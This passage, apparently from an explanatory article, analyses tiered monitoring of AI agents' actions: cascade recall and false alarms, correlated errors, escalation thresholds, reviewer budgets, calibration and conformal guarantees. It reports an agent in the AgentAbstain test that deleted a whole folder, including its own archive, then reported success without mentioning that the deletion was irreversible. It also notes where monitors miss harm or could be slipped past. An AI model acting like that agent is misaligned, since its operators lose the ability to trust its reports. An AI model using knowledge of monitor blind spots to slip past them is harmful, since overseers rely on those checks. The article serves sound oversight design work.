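In the process, tier 2 goes from upholding the flags on 90% of the harmful actions it receives to upholding 86%. The model hasn't changed, and the rate falls because the most obvious cases no longer reach it.

An "unsure" outcome also makes recall harder to define. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of rules and several language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Each monitor could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review" (pass the case to a person). One judge returned "review" on 47 of the 560. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. Changing how "review" was counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. An escalated harmful action is caught only if the next tier judges it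 correctly, so the recall of a tier that escalates cases means little without the recall of whatever follows it.

### When tiers fail on the same cases

Developers usually know how a monitor performs on a general test set, and it is tempting to multiply those averages. Suppose that tier 2, run on all traffic, would flag 0.5% of harmless actions. Tier 1 flags 5%. Multiplying gives 0.025%, or 250 false alarms a day, but the company has 2,000. The harmless actions explain the difference:

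| Harmless actions | Tier 2 would flag | Tier 2 would clear |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 flags | 2,000 | 47,995 |
| Tier 1 clears | 3,000 | 946,905 |

Tier 2 flags about 0.3% of the harmless actions that tier 1 clears, but 4% of those that tier 1 flags, because the two tiers make some of the same mistakes. For example, a small classifier flags a legitimate command that deletes a hundred old branches, and a large model may well flag it too. Multiplying the tiers' average flag rates for harmless actions is only correct if their errors are *independent*, meaning that tier 2 is equally likely to flag a harmless action whether or not tier 1 flagged it.

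Statisticians correct the product with a covariance, which measures how much more often two errors coincide than they would by chance. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, uses this version for tests in sequence. In the terms used here, with R₂ and A₂ for tier 2's average rates on all traffic, it becomes

recall = r₁ × R₂ + covariance among harmful actions

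false positive rate = a₁ × A₂ + covariance among harmless actions

The second covariance is 0.175% in the example, seven times the product it corrects.

Real tests can have errors this strongly correlated. Fanshawe and colleagues report on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. A clinic that assumed independence and used the second test to confirm the first would have expected about 9% of the false alarms to recur, but 49% would have. Running the same monitor twice is an extreme case, but two models trained on similar data and given the same prompt may make errors that are nearly as correlated.

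The correlation matters more for some rates than for others. Böttcher and colleagues note that the tiers' separate rates limit the combined ones, however the errors coincide. Suppose tier 2 on its own would catch 88% of harmful actions. When both tiers must agree, recall then has to lie between 83% and 88%, so the simple product, 84%, can't be far wrong. But the number of false alarms could be anything from 0 to 5,000. A company that knows only the average rates of its two tiers can therefore estimate recall fairly well, but to estimate the number of false alarms it has to run tier 2 on actions that tier 1 has flagged.

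#### Why a weak first tier can help a strong second one

The table also shows that tier 2 alone would raise 5,000 false alarms a day, 3,000 more than the cascade, because tier 1 clears 3,000 harmless actions that tier 2 would have flagged. But tier 1 also clears 2.5 harmful actions that tier 2 would have caught. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that a cascade sometimes slightly outperforms its own stronger model because the first stage clears harmless actions that the stronger model would have flagged, though they warn that the gain may not hold against an attacker who looks for ways past the first stage.

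The comparison slightly favors the cascade, because tier 2 alone could also reduce its false alarms by using a stricter threshold, though it would then catch fewer harmful actions. A fair test would set tier 2's threshold so that it also caught 85.5 harmful actions, and then compare the number of false alarms. The cascade would have fewer only if tier 1 detected something that tier 2 misses or misreads.

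That condition can fail. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares cheap AI judges with more expensive ones, in a cascade that keeps the cheap judge's confident verdicts and passes the rest to the expensive one. Such a cascade can beat the expensive judge only on cases that the cheap judge gets right and the expensive one gets wrong, and there were few of these. The judges' shared errors were most common among the cheap judge's most confident verdicts, which the cascade keeps.

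#### Which tiers to combine

Correlated errors can help or hurt, depending on how the monitors' verdicts are combined. In Yang's tests, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but they missed 29. If either judge can block an action, the second judge therefore added much less protection than its own accuracy suggested. If both must agree to block, the overlap helps, because both judges caught 471 of the 560 actions, or 84%, compared with the 80% expected from independent errors.

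A tier that confirms another's flags should therefore recognize the same harmful actions but raise different false alarms. A backstop should catch harmful actions that the first tier misses, and a different kind of monitor may do this better than a second model. Yang's rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than either of the two judges. Yet the rules and one judge together missed only 7 actions, close to the 8 expected if their errors were independent. The sample was too small to establish that they were. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions on a set of cloud and infrastructure tasks that they were not written for.

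Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% if "review" counts as a miss. But when Yang combined the rules with any three of the four judges, the new pack caught nothing extra, because the judges already caught those cases.

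## How should a fixed oversight budget be divided?

An extra check that catches nothing new, like Yang's pack of cloud rules, wastes money, but even one that catches more harm can cost more than it saves. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats this trade-off as the central difficulty of overseeing AI. A person with enough time could usually work out whether an action was harmful, but nobody has that much time for every action, so the operator has to decide how much to spend on each one. If the hypothetical company with a million actions a day spends $2,000 a day on oversight and divides it evenly, each action gets a fifth of a cent, which would pay for a small classifier and little else.

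### When escalation pays

Suppose that the cheap check leaves the company with an estimate, p, of the probability that an action is harmful. (Getting from a monitor's score to such a probability is a separate problem.) The company can allow the action, block it or escalate it. Let L be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, F the cost of blocking a harmless one, c the price of the next tier, b that tier's recall and a its false positive rate. The expected costs are

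allow: p × L

block: (1 − p) × F

escalate: c + p × (1 − b) × L + (1 − p) × a × F

The cost of escalating has three parts: the price of the check, the harm it misses and the harmless actions it wrongly blocks. Escalating costs less than allowing when

p > (c + aF) ÷ (bL + aF)

and less than blocking when

p < ((1 − a)F − c) ÷ ((1 − a)F + (1 − b)L)

Suppose that allowing a harmful action costs the company $10,000, wrongly blocking a harmless one costs $5, and each review by a model costs 2 cents. The reviewer has the same rates as the company's second tier, catching 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocking 4% of harmless ones. The company should then escalate actions whose probability of harm is between about 1 in 41,000 (0.22 ÷ 9,000.2) and about 1 in 210 (4.78 ÷ 1,004.8), allow those below this range and block those above it. Without a reviewer, it should block everything above about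 1 in 2,000.

The company's first tier sorts actions well enough for this rule. About 1 in 190,000 of the actions it clears is harmful, so these can go ahead. About 1 in 530 of the actions it flags is harmful, so these should go to the reviewer. Allowing all the flagged actions would cost $950,000 a day in expected harm, and blocking them all would cost $250,000. Escalating them would cost about $106,000, of which $1,000 is the reviewer's fees and most of the rest is harm that the reviewer misses.

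The reviewer's price also has little effect on the lower limit, because its false alarms cost ten times as much, an average of 20 cents per harmless action (4% of $5). Making the reviewer free would move the limit only from 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 45,000, while halving its false positive rate would move it to 1 in 75,000.

As before, a and b have to be the reviewer's rates on the cases in question. Among the actions that tier 1 cleared, the reviewer would wrongly flag only 0.3% of the harmless ones but catch only half of the harmful ones. Sending it all these actions would cost about $34,000 a day in fees and wrong blocks and avert $25,000 of harm. The cost would still exceed the harm averted, but by much less than the standard rates suggest.

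The rule comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two such limits for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas that match the ones above when the test is free. One study it reviews estimated the limits for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable patients, testing made sense when the probability of disease was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, who had more to lose from a missed diagnosis, the range was 0.08% to 23%.

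Their review also suggests that people are bad at setting such thresholds by intuition. Most doctors said they would not treat a type of tuberculosis that is hard to confirm unless its probability was at least 20–50%, while the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment was around 2–3%. The doctors may have had good reasons that the calculation left out, but an operator who relies on intuition could easily be off by a similar factor.

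Language models that decide for themselves when to escalate have a similar problem. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses the simplest form of the rule, in which the reviewer is always right and the lower limit is c ÷ L. It proves that any systematic bias in the estimated probability adds to the expected cost. It also tests eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, where each model could act on its own answer or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right exceeded about 53%, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was 91%. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the right threshold was 75%. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 65% of the time by default, and 87% of the time when it was told the cost ratio and allowed to reason for longer. An operator who leaves escalation to the agent's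 judgment therefore gets a threshold that varies by model and may not match the operator's own costs.

### When to ask a person

Suppose the next tier is a person who takes five minutes, costs $5, catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The upper limit is then (4.90 − 5) ÷ 504.90, which is negative, so asking the person is worse than blocking at every value of p. This is because asking costs $5 but prevents wrong blocks worth at most $4.90 per harmless action.

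More generally, escalation can be the best choice for some value of p only if

c < (b − a) × FL ÷ (L + F)

When L is much larger than F, the right-hand side is close to (b − a) × F. A check that costs more than a wrong block is therefore never worth buying, however severe the harm, because the company can block the action instead.

Refusing an action does little harm only if the agent can find another way to do its job. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic returns each refusal to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, so a false positive usually leads to just one retry. The system asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This cap makes sense because F rises with each refusal. The first may cost a few cents, but after several the agent has probably run out of alternatives, and another could make the whole task fail.

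Sometimes there is no alternative from the start. If a wrong block delays a software release, it might cost $500:

| Loss from missed harm | Cost of a wrong block | Next tier | Escalate above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5 | Model, $0.02 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 210 |
| $10,000 | $5 | Person, $5 | Never | 1 in 2,000 |
| $10,000 | $500 | Model, $0.02 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 3 |
| $10,000 | $500 | Person, $5 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 2 |
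| $1,000,000 | $500 | Person, $5 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 100 |

If each wrong block costs $500, using the person is cheaper overall than using the model at every value of p, even though asking the person costs 250 times as much as running the model. For each harmless action, the model's wrong blocks now cost $20 on average, while the person costs $5 to ask and an average of $10 in wrong blocks. When harm is rare, running the model first and asking the person only about the actions it flags is cheaper still.

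The "never" in the table is sensitive to F, the cost of a wrong block. If F is above about $5.40 and the other numbers stay the same, asking a person is worthwhile for some actions. An operator who doesn't know F to within a factor of two can't tell whether human review is worthwhile for ordinary actions, but it clearly is when interruptions are expensive.

### When there are more cases than reviewers

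These limits assume the company can buy as many reviews as it wants. If it can't, it should use its scarce resource where each unit prevents the most expected harm. Suppose a reviewer has two hours left today, and every action she doesn't reach will go ahead because refusing it would cost too much. She catches 95% of harmful actions, and her wrong blocks are rare enough to ignore.

| Waiting for review | Cases | p | Loss | Minutes each | Harm averted per case | Per minute |
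|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a live database | 2 | 1 in 200 | $100,000 | 30 | $475 | $15.80 |
| Bulk branch deletions | 10 | 1 in 20 | $500 | 2 | $23.75 | $11.90 |
| Payments to new accounts | 20 | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | 5 | $47.50 | $9.50 |

Reviewing the whole queue would take three hours. If she works down the last column, she reviews both database changes, all the deletions and eight of the payments, averting about $1,570 of expected harm. If she started with the cases most likely to be harmful, she would spend the two hours on deletions and payments, never reach the database changes, and avert about $1,190.

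One more minute of the reviewer's time would go to another payment and avert $9.50 of harm. That $9.50 is the *shadow price* of her time, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. It can be far from the market price, which here is her pay of $1 a minute. The escalation rule should therefore count a five-minute review as costing $47.50 instead of $5. For an action that could lose $10,000 and would cost $500 to block wrongly, this raises the rule's lower limit from 1 in 630 to 1 in 165. The limit falls back when the queue empties. If the shadow price stays well above her pay for weeks, the company should hire another reviewer.

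Shadow prices matter most when the load varies. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms such as Facebook, which in 2023 had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms typically sent a post to a person if a model's score fell between two fixed thresholds. This created a backlog on busy days and left reviewers idle on quiet days, when they could have been checking posts just outside the thresholds. Lykouris and Weng's method instead sends a post to review only if the expected loss from trusting the model exceeds an estimate of the delay the post would impose on others. The estimate is based on how many similar posts are already waiting, so the length of the queue acts as the shadow price. They also point out that a borderline score isn't always the best reason for a review, because the model may be more uncertain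 about some kinds of post than about others with the same average score.

On a social network, an unreviewed post does more harm as it gets more views, so the order of review matters as well as which posts are reviewed (*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, 2025). Order also matters when agents' actions are reviewed after the fact. A leaked password can do more damage every hour it stays valid, so reviewing it is more urgent than reviewing a deletion that someone can still reverse.

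Reviewers may also become less accurate as they handle more cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability is 100% for the first 25 cases, then falls by two percentage points with each further case to a minimum of 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the system escalated everything, compared with 42% when it escalated about two thirds. The simulation assumes this fatigue instead of measuring it, so the numbers are only illustrative. If real reviewers tire in a similar way, each unnecessary escalation also makes them more likely to miss dangerous actions in later cases.

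The same reasoning helps to choose how strong a check to buy. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for moving up one level at a time, under which the next level is worth buying only if its extra cost is less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a 20-cent reviewer has 95% recall, compared with 90% for the 2-cent one, and the same false positive rate. The upgrade costs 18 cents and prevents an expected loss of 5% of p × $10,000, so it pays for itself when p is above about 1 in 2,800. It is therefore worth buying for the actions that tier 1 flags, since about 1 in 530 of them are harmful.

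An operator can also set a budget for risk instead of for reviews. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes pricing each action as an insurer would and letting it run only if what remains of a fixed reserve can cover the price. Otherwise the system substitutes a safer action or escalates. This limits the total risk an agent can build up through many slightly risky actions, but it depends on the same estimates of p and L.

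### Which cases to flag first

Sometimes the limit is on false alarms. Developers might tolerate interruptions on 1% of harmless actions, for example, and want to catch as much harm as possible within that limit. The *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a result in statistics from 1933, gives the best way to do this. Let x be everything the monitor observes about an action. The *likelihood ratio* is

Λ(x) = probability of seeing x if the action is harmful ÷ probability of seeing x if it is harmless

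Suppose a monitor flags every action with Λ(x) ≥ γ, with the threshold γ set so that it flags exactly a share α of harmless actions. By the lemma, no other rule based on the same observations can have higher recall without flagging a larger share of them. *Networked Decision Making for Poisson Processes* (2012) states the lemma in this form for nuclear detection.

The reason is the same as for the reviewer's two hours, except that the limited resource is false alarms. Suppose a probe gives scores between 0.90 and 0.95 to 30% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and scores above 0.95 to 10% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, because harmless test scripts full of fake passwords score highly. The likelihood ratio is 30 in the lower band and 5 in the higher one. If the company can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless actions, it can flag the lower band and catch 30% of harmful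 actions. Flagging half of the higher band instead would produce as many false alarms but catch only 5%. Flagging the highest scores first is optimal only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score.

The ratio also determines p:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)) × Λ(x)

For actions with the same prevalence, then, ranking by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking by p. But the lemma treats every missed harm as equally bad. If losses differ, the company should multiply the ratio by the loss before ranking. A database deletion with a ratio of 5 and a possible loss of $100,000 then ranks well above a file edit with a ratio of 50 and a possible loss of $100.

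Ray applies the lemma to checks on agents' actions and concludes that no ensemble or other way of combining scores can beat the likelihood-ratio rule if it uses the same information. Once a monitor ranks cases well, more money should therefore go towards giving it new information, for instance by letting it open the script that a command will run. The result assumes that the monitor's decisions don't affect what it sees next, which is false when an agent responds to a refusal by trying something else. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses the lemma to combine several monitors under an average budget and reports more than double the recall of a simple baseline.

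### Spending by possible consequence

The lower limit for escalation is roughly inversely proportional to the possible loss, L. In the last two rows of the table of limits, a hundredfold increase in L means that a person should look at actions about a hundred times less likely to be harmful. This is the argument for dividing the budget according to the worst harm an action could do instead of evenly. If only one action in 1,000 could do serious damage, spending 100 times as much on checking each of those actions raises the total cost by about 10%. Checks that would be far too expensive to run on every file read can then be affordable for those few actions.

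Consequential actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the hypothetical company would have 8,000 irreversible actions a day. It could spend $400 of its $2,000 on running a small classifier on every action and still have 20 cents for each irreversible one, ten times what its reviewer model costs per action.

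*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes setting levels of monitoring this way. A consequence counts as high if it is severe or irreversible. Existing safeguards don't lower the rating, so a company can't cut its checks because of a safeguard that nobody has tested. Srivastava has not yet tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions. A company can also make consequential actions easier to find by sending them all through a few points, much as it lets only a few employees make payments from its bank account.

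The weakness of this approach is that someone must first recognize which actions are consequential. If the company wrongly labels an action as trivial, that action gets less checking than it would under an even split. The agent itself is an unreliable guide. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to archive one file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. It deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible.

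Labels on tools are not much better. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents use and sorted them into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. They compared 481 of these classifications with developers' own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and found that the hints implied a different class for 118 tools. If actions in the upper three classes needed approval, 20 tools would require it under the registry's ratings but not under the hints. The registry is only a draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings with help from an AI, he agreed with 75 and chose a higher class for 67.

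A tool's name isn't enough to classify an action. Restoring a file from a backup can erase a colleague's later edits, and people may have read a public message before it is deleted. A web request may be harmless until the agent has read something private. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put unknown tools in the highest class, and move outgoing requests there once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. On recordings of harmless benchmark runs, their cautious version would have required approval for about 22% of actions. Benchmarks probably contain more consequential actions than ordinary work does, but 22% is far above 0.8%, and at that rate much of the saving disappears.

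In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode, the reviewer model correctly identified the dangerous operation, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but mistakenly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In the escalation rule's terms, it estimated L correctly but underestimated p. A sensible budget should therefore cover good estimates of both and reserve some resources for random audits of actions that looked trivial.

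### Making one review cover many cases

A budget also covers more cases if one verdict can apply to many of them. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google used this approach to enforce a policy restricting sexual content in image ads, when running a large model on every ad was impractical. The system started with 400 million images from 30 days of ads and selected those that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or scored highly on a cheaper model. It then dropped inactive ads, duplicates and images that the large model had already reviewed, and took a varied sample of the rest. About 400,000 images, or 0.1%, went to the large model.

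The system copied each verdict to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads it labelled as violations, and used the new labels to choose candidates for the next round. It labelled about twice as many images as an older model that did not use a large language model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy. Because the system chose candidates largely by their similarity to known violations, a new kind of violation from a new account could easily have gone unreviewed.

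Reusing the verdict from one $5 human review for 1,000 near-identical actions brings the cost down to half a cent per action. It is then worth asking a person even when a wrong block costs only $5, for actions with a probability of harm between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 100. But a wrong verdict also applies to all 1,000 actions, and agents' actions are harder to group than images. Whether an image breaks the policy doesn't depend on where it appears, but identical commands can have different effects, like the two uploads in the Tether example. A company could reasonably reuse a verdict on installing one exact version of a package. For an upload, it would also have to confirm that the file and the destination were the same as before.

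## How are the thresholds between tiers chosen?

The limits in the escalation rule are probabilities of harm, such as 1 in 41,000, but a monitor produces a score, and a score of 0.3 from one probe can correspond to a quite different probability than 0.3 from another. Developers can set a first threshold without estimating probabilities by choosing a score that escalates only as many cases as the next tier can handle.

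### A first threshold from recorded traffic

Suppose the hypothetical company's reviewer model can review 50,000 of the million actions its agents perform each day. The company scores a random sample of 10,000 recent actions with its first-tier classifier. Since the reviewer can handle 5% of actions, the company sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, the score that only 500 of the 10,000 actions exceed. Ideally the sample would contain only harmless actions, but the company doesn't need to check each one. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the sample contains about one harmful action, which barely changes the percentile.

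Next, the company runs the classifier on known harmful actions from past incidents or staged tests, though finding enough of them can be difficult. If 95 out of 100 score above the threshold, tier 1's estimated recall is 95%. If only 60 do, the company needs a better classifier or a bigger reviewer budget, because lowering the threshold would overfill the queue.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also used the budget to set how many cases to escalate, but they escalated cases from the middle of the ranking. Their probe looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and they sent the cases closest to its median score to a language model. This suited their test sets, where half the cases were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. In the company's traffic,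 the median action is something like a routine file read, and the doubtful cases are near the top of the ranking.

### Tuning the tiers together

A developer might tune each tier separately until it flags, say, 1% of ordinary harmless actions. Suppose that at this setting the company's tier 1 flags 80% of harmful actions, and tier 2 upholds 95% of those flags and 20% of the false flags. The table compares this with the earlier cascade, which has a looser tier 1 and a stricter tier 2.

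| Actions per day | Each tier tuned alone | Tiers tuned together |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, flagged by tier 1 | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Harmful, flagged by tier 1 | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless, blocked | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful, blocked | 76 | 85.5 |

Both versions block the same number of harmless actions, but the first misses 9.5 more harmful actions a day and leaves four fifths of the reviewer's capacity unused. Separate tuning performs worse because a false alarm has different consequences at each tier. When tier 1 flags a harmless action, the company pays for one more run of tier 2, but if tier 2 also flags it, the agent's work stops.

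Tuning each threshold separately also doesn't account for tier 2 making more errors on the cases tier 1 sends it. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) calls this adverse selection.

To tune the tiers together, the company runs both on the same labelled sample and stores both scores for every action. It can then calculate the cost, recall and false alarms for any pair of thresholds without running the models again, discard the pairs that exceed its limits, and choose the remaining pair with the highest recall. Tier 2 has to score the whole sample because moving tier 1's threshold changes which actions tier 2 receives.

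With 50 candidate values for each threshold, there are 2,500 combinations for two thresholds and more than 300 million for five. Zellinger and Thomson avoid searching them all by modelling how each model's confidence depends on that of the model before it. For cascades of three or more models, their method improved their measure of the trade-off between errors and cost by 4.3% on average over a standard search method, and by 10.2% with 30 or fewer training examples. The standard method also tunes all the thresholds together, so these figures do not measure the benefit of tuning them together rather than separately.

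For a first tier with two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues use a simpler procedure. The developer starts by sending every case to the expensive model, then shifts cases to the probe from both ends of the ranking. The probe clears the cases with the lowest scores and flags those with the highest. At each step, the developer extends whichever end adds the least error per call saved, stopping when the cost fits the budget.

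Kramár and colleagues count a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks. The company can calculate its own ratio. Another point of false positives would add about 10,000 wrong blocks a day, costing $50,000 at $5 each. Losing a point of recall would mean missing one more harmful action a day, costing $10,000, so the company's ratio is 5 to 1.

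Poor thresholds can waste much of a cascade's potential savings. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems that filter documents with a cheap model backed by an expensive one. Two of them, LOTUS and BARGAIN, used the same cheap models, which could have settled almost the same share of documents in both systems with ideal thresholds. With the thresholds the systems actually chose, LOTUS kept a larger share of documents away from the expensive model on all ten tasks, by at least 10 percentage points on each and over 40 on three. One possible reason is that BARGAIN's two thresholds had to be symmetrical, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Symmetrical thresholds would suit monitors badly, since nearly all their cases belong at one end of the scale.

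Tuning a cascade can also be expensive. A third system in the comparison had such high design costs that it cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the expensive model on every document. A company with a million actions a day could spread the design costs over far more cases, but it would have to pay again each time its traffic changed.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency of harm, so that 20% of the actions that score 0.2 are harmful:

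P(harmful | score = s) = s

Raw scores rarely have this property. Hou and colleagues found that small language models tended to be overconfident and that the size of the error varied by task. They concluded that developers have to reset thresholds for each task.

The usual repair is to fit a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies on labelled cases. Zellinger and Thomson use logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

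p = σ(a × score + b)

where σ is the same sigmoid function that probes use, and the labelled cases determine a and b. As long as a is positive, this leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so a threshold at the 95th percentile flags the same actions before and after. A developer who only wants to fill the reviewer's queue can therefore skip calibration. It becomes necessary for applying limits based on losses, or for comparing scores from different monitors.

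Calibration holds only at the prevalence of the data behind it. Developers often calibrate on a test set that is half harmful, because random traffic contains too few harmful actions. To convert the result to real traffic, they have to adjust the odds:

real odds = test odds × (odds of harm in real traffic ÷ odds of harm in the test set)

A calibrated score of 0.99 on the balanced test set means the odds of harm are 99 to 1. In the company's traffic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. A blocking threshold of 0.5 would block anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

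For its 2-cent reviewer, the company wanted to escalate actions with more than a 1 in 41,000 chance of being harmful and block those with more than a 1 in 210 chance. These limits correspond to scores of about 0.20 and 0.98 on the test set's scale. If harmful actions became ten times as common, the score thresholds would drop to about 0.02 and 0.83. A company that kept the old thresholds would still clear actions that scored 0.1, which should now be reviewed, and would pay to review actions that scored 0.9, which would cost less to block. The conversion also assumes that only the number of harmful actions has changed, and not how the monitor scores them.

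### Measuring a monitor where false alarms are rare

Each threshold gives a monitor one false positive rate and one recall. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it, called AUROC, equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, but they are the only ones the company could tolerate in a tier that blocks actions.

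Two hypothetical monitors, A and B, both have an AUROC of 0.95. A scores 90% of harmful actions above every harmless one and the other 10% at random. B scores 5% of harmless actions above every harmful one and the rest below. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 90% of harmful actions and B catches none. But B would be the better first tier for a company that could escalate 6% of its traffic, because it would escalate every harmful action, while A would miss more than 9% of them.

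A more useful measure is *recall at a fixed false positive rate*. The developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags a chosen share of harmless actions, such as 1%, and reports the recall at that threshold. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms affect users directly, although probes could serve as a first filter.

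Recall at a single rate is noisy. With 10,000 harmless actions and a rate of 0.1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, so a few mislabelled actions can shift it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead use *log-space AUROC*, which covers a range of low rates and gives every tenfold step equal weight. Scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1, it is

log-space AUROC = (1 ÷ ln(b ÷ a)) × ∫ₐᵇ (recall at rate x ÷ x) dx

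They set a to 0.001 and b to 0.1, so rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as rates from 1% to 10%. On this measure, monitor A scores 0.90 and monitor B scores 0.15. The range should match the tier's purpose. The company's blocking tier wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless actions, so most of this range is too high for it.

### How much data a threshold needs

Low rates are hard to measure. If a monitor flags 40 of 10,000 harmless actions, the estimated false positive rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly

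0.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.004 × 0.996 ÷ 10,000) = 0.4% ± 0.12%

The true rate is therefore probably between about 0.3% and 0.5%, or 3,000 to 5,000 false alarms a day at a million actions a day. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. Samples of harmful cases are usually smaller. Kramár and colleagues had 8,283 ordinary short prompts in their validation data, but only 483 short attacks.

The formula assumes the actions are independent. If the 10,000 actions came from only 90 long sessions, they would provide much less information, because one unusual project can cause dozens of similar false alarms.

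At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, a session of 200 independent checks has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Given the uncertainty in the rate, the chance could be anywhere from 45% to 63%. For the chance to fall to 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.026% per check, or 1 in 3,900. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor is that good would take about 11,700 independent harmless actions with no false alarms. Since errors tend to cluster, the company would do better to replay whole harmless sessions and count how many contain a wrong block.

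### Thresholds with guarantees

*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that a threshold that did well on a validation set does not guarantee recall or precision on new cases. When many candidate thresholds are compared, the best one usually leads partly because of luck.

C. K. Chow published a rule in 1970 for when a classifier should decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs t, the classifier should answer only when

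max(p, 1 − p) ≥ 1 − t

With t = 0.1, a monitor would clear actions whose probability of harm is below 10%, block those above 90% and pass the rest on. No other rule makes fewer errors than Chow's while passing on the same share of cases. The company's two limits extend this idea to unequal losses and a fallible reviewer. But Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and it leaves no margin for errors in estimating them.

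#### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods need no probabilities. They choose a threshold directly from labelled cases, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend them to errors such as missed harm. To limit misses to a share α, the company takes n known harmful actions and picks the highest threshold for which

(missed actions + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the monitor misses the next harmful action. With 100 known cases and a limit of 10%, the monitor may miss at most nine. For a limit of 1%, the company needs at least 99 cases, and with only 99 the monitor has to catch them all.

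The chance of missing the next harmful action is then at most α, even if the monitor's scores are poor, though a poor monitor will meet this limit only by flagging nearly everything. The guarantee requires the known cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. It also requires an error that never grows as the monitor flags more actions, which is true of missed harm but not of the share of flags that are wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) drops this second condition and instead requires the procedure to be stable.

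The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, but the company has only one. With 100 cases and nine misses, the true miss rate will exceed 15% about one time in 20. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the miss rate averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

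#### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets. The paper studies AI judges that predict which of two answers people would prefer. A cheap judge goes first, and its verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the comparison goes to a stronger judge. If even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the system gives no verdict.

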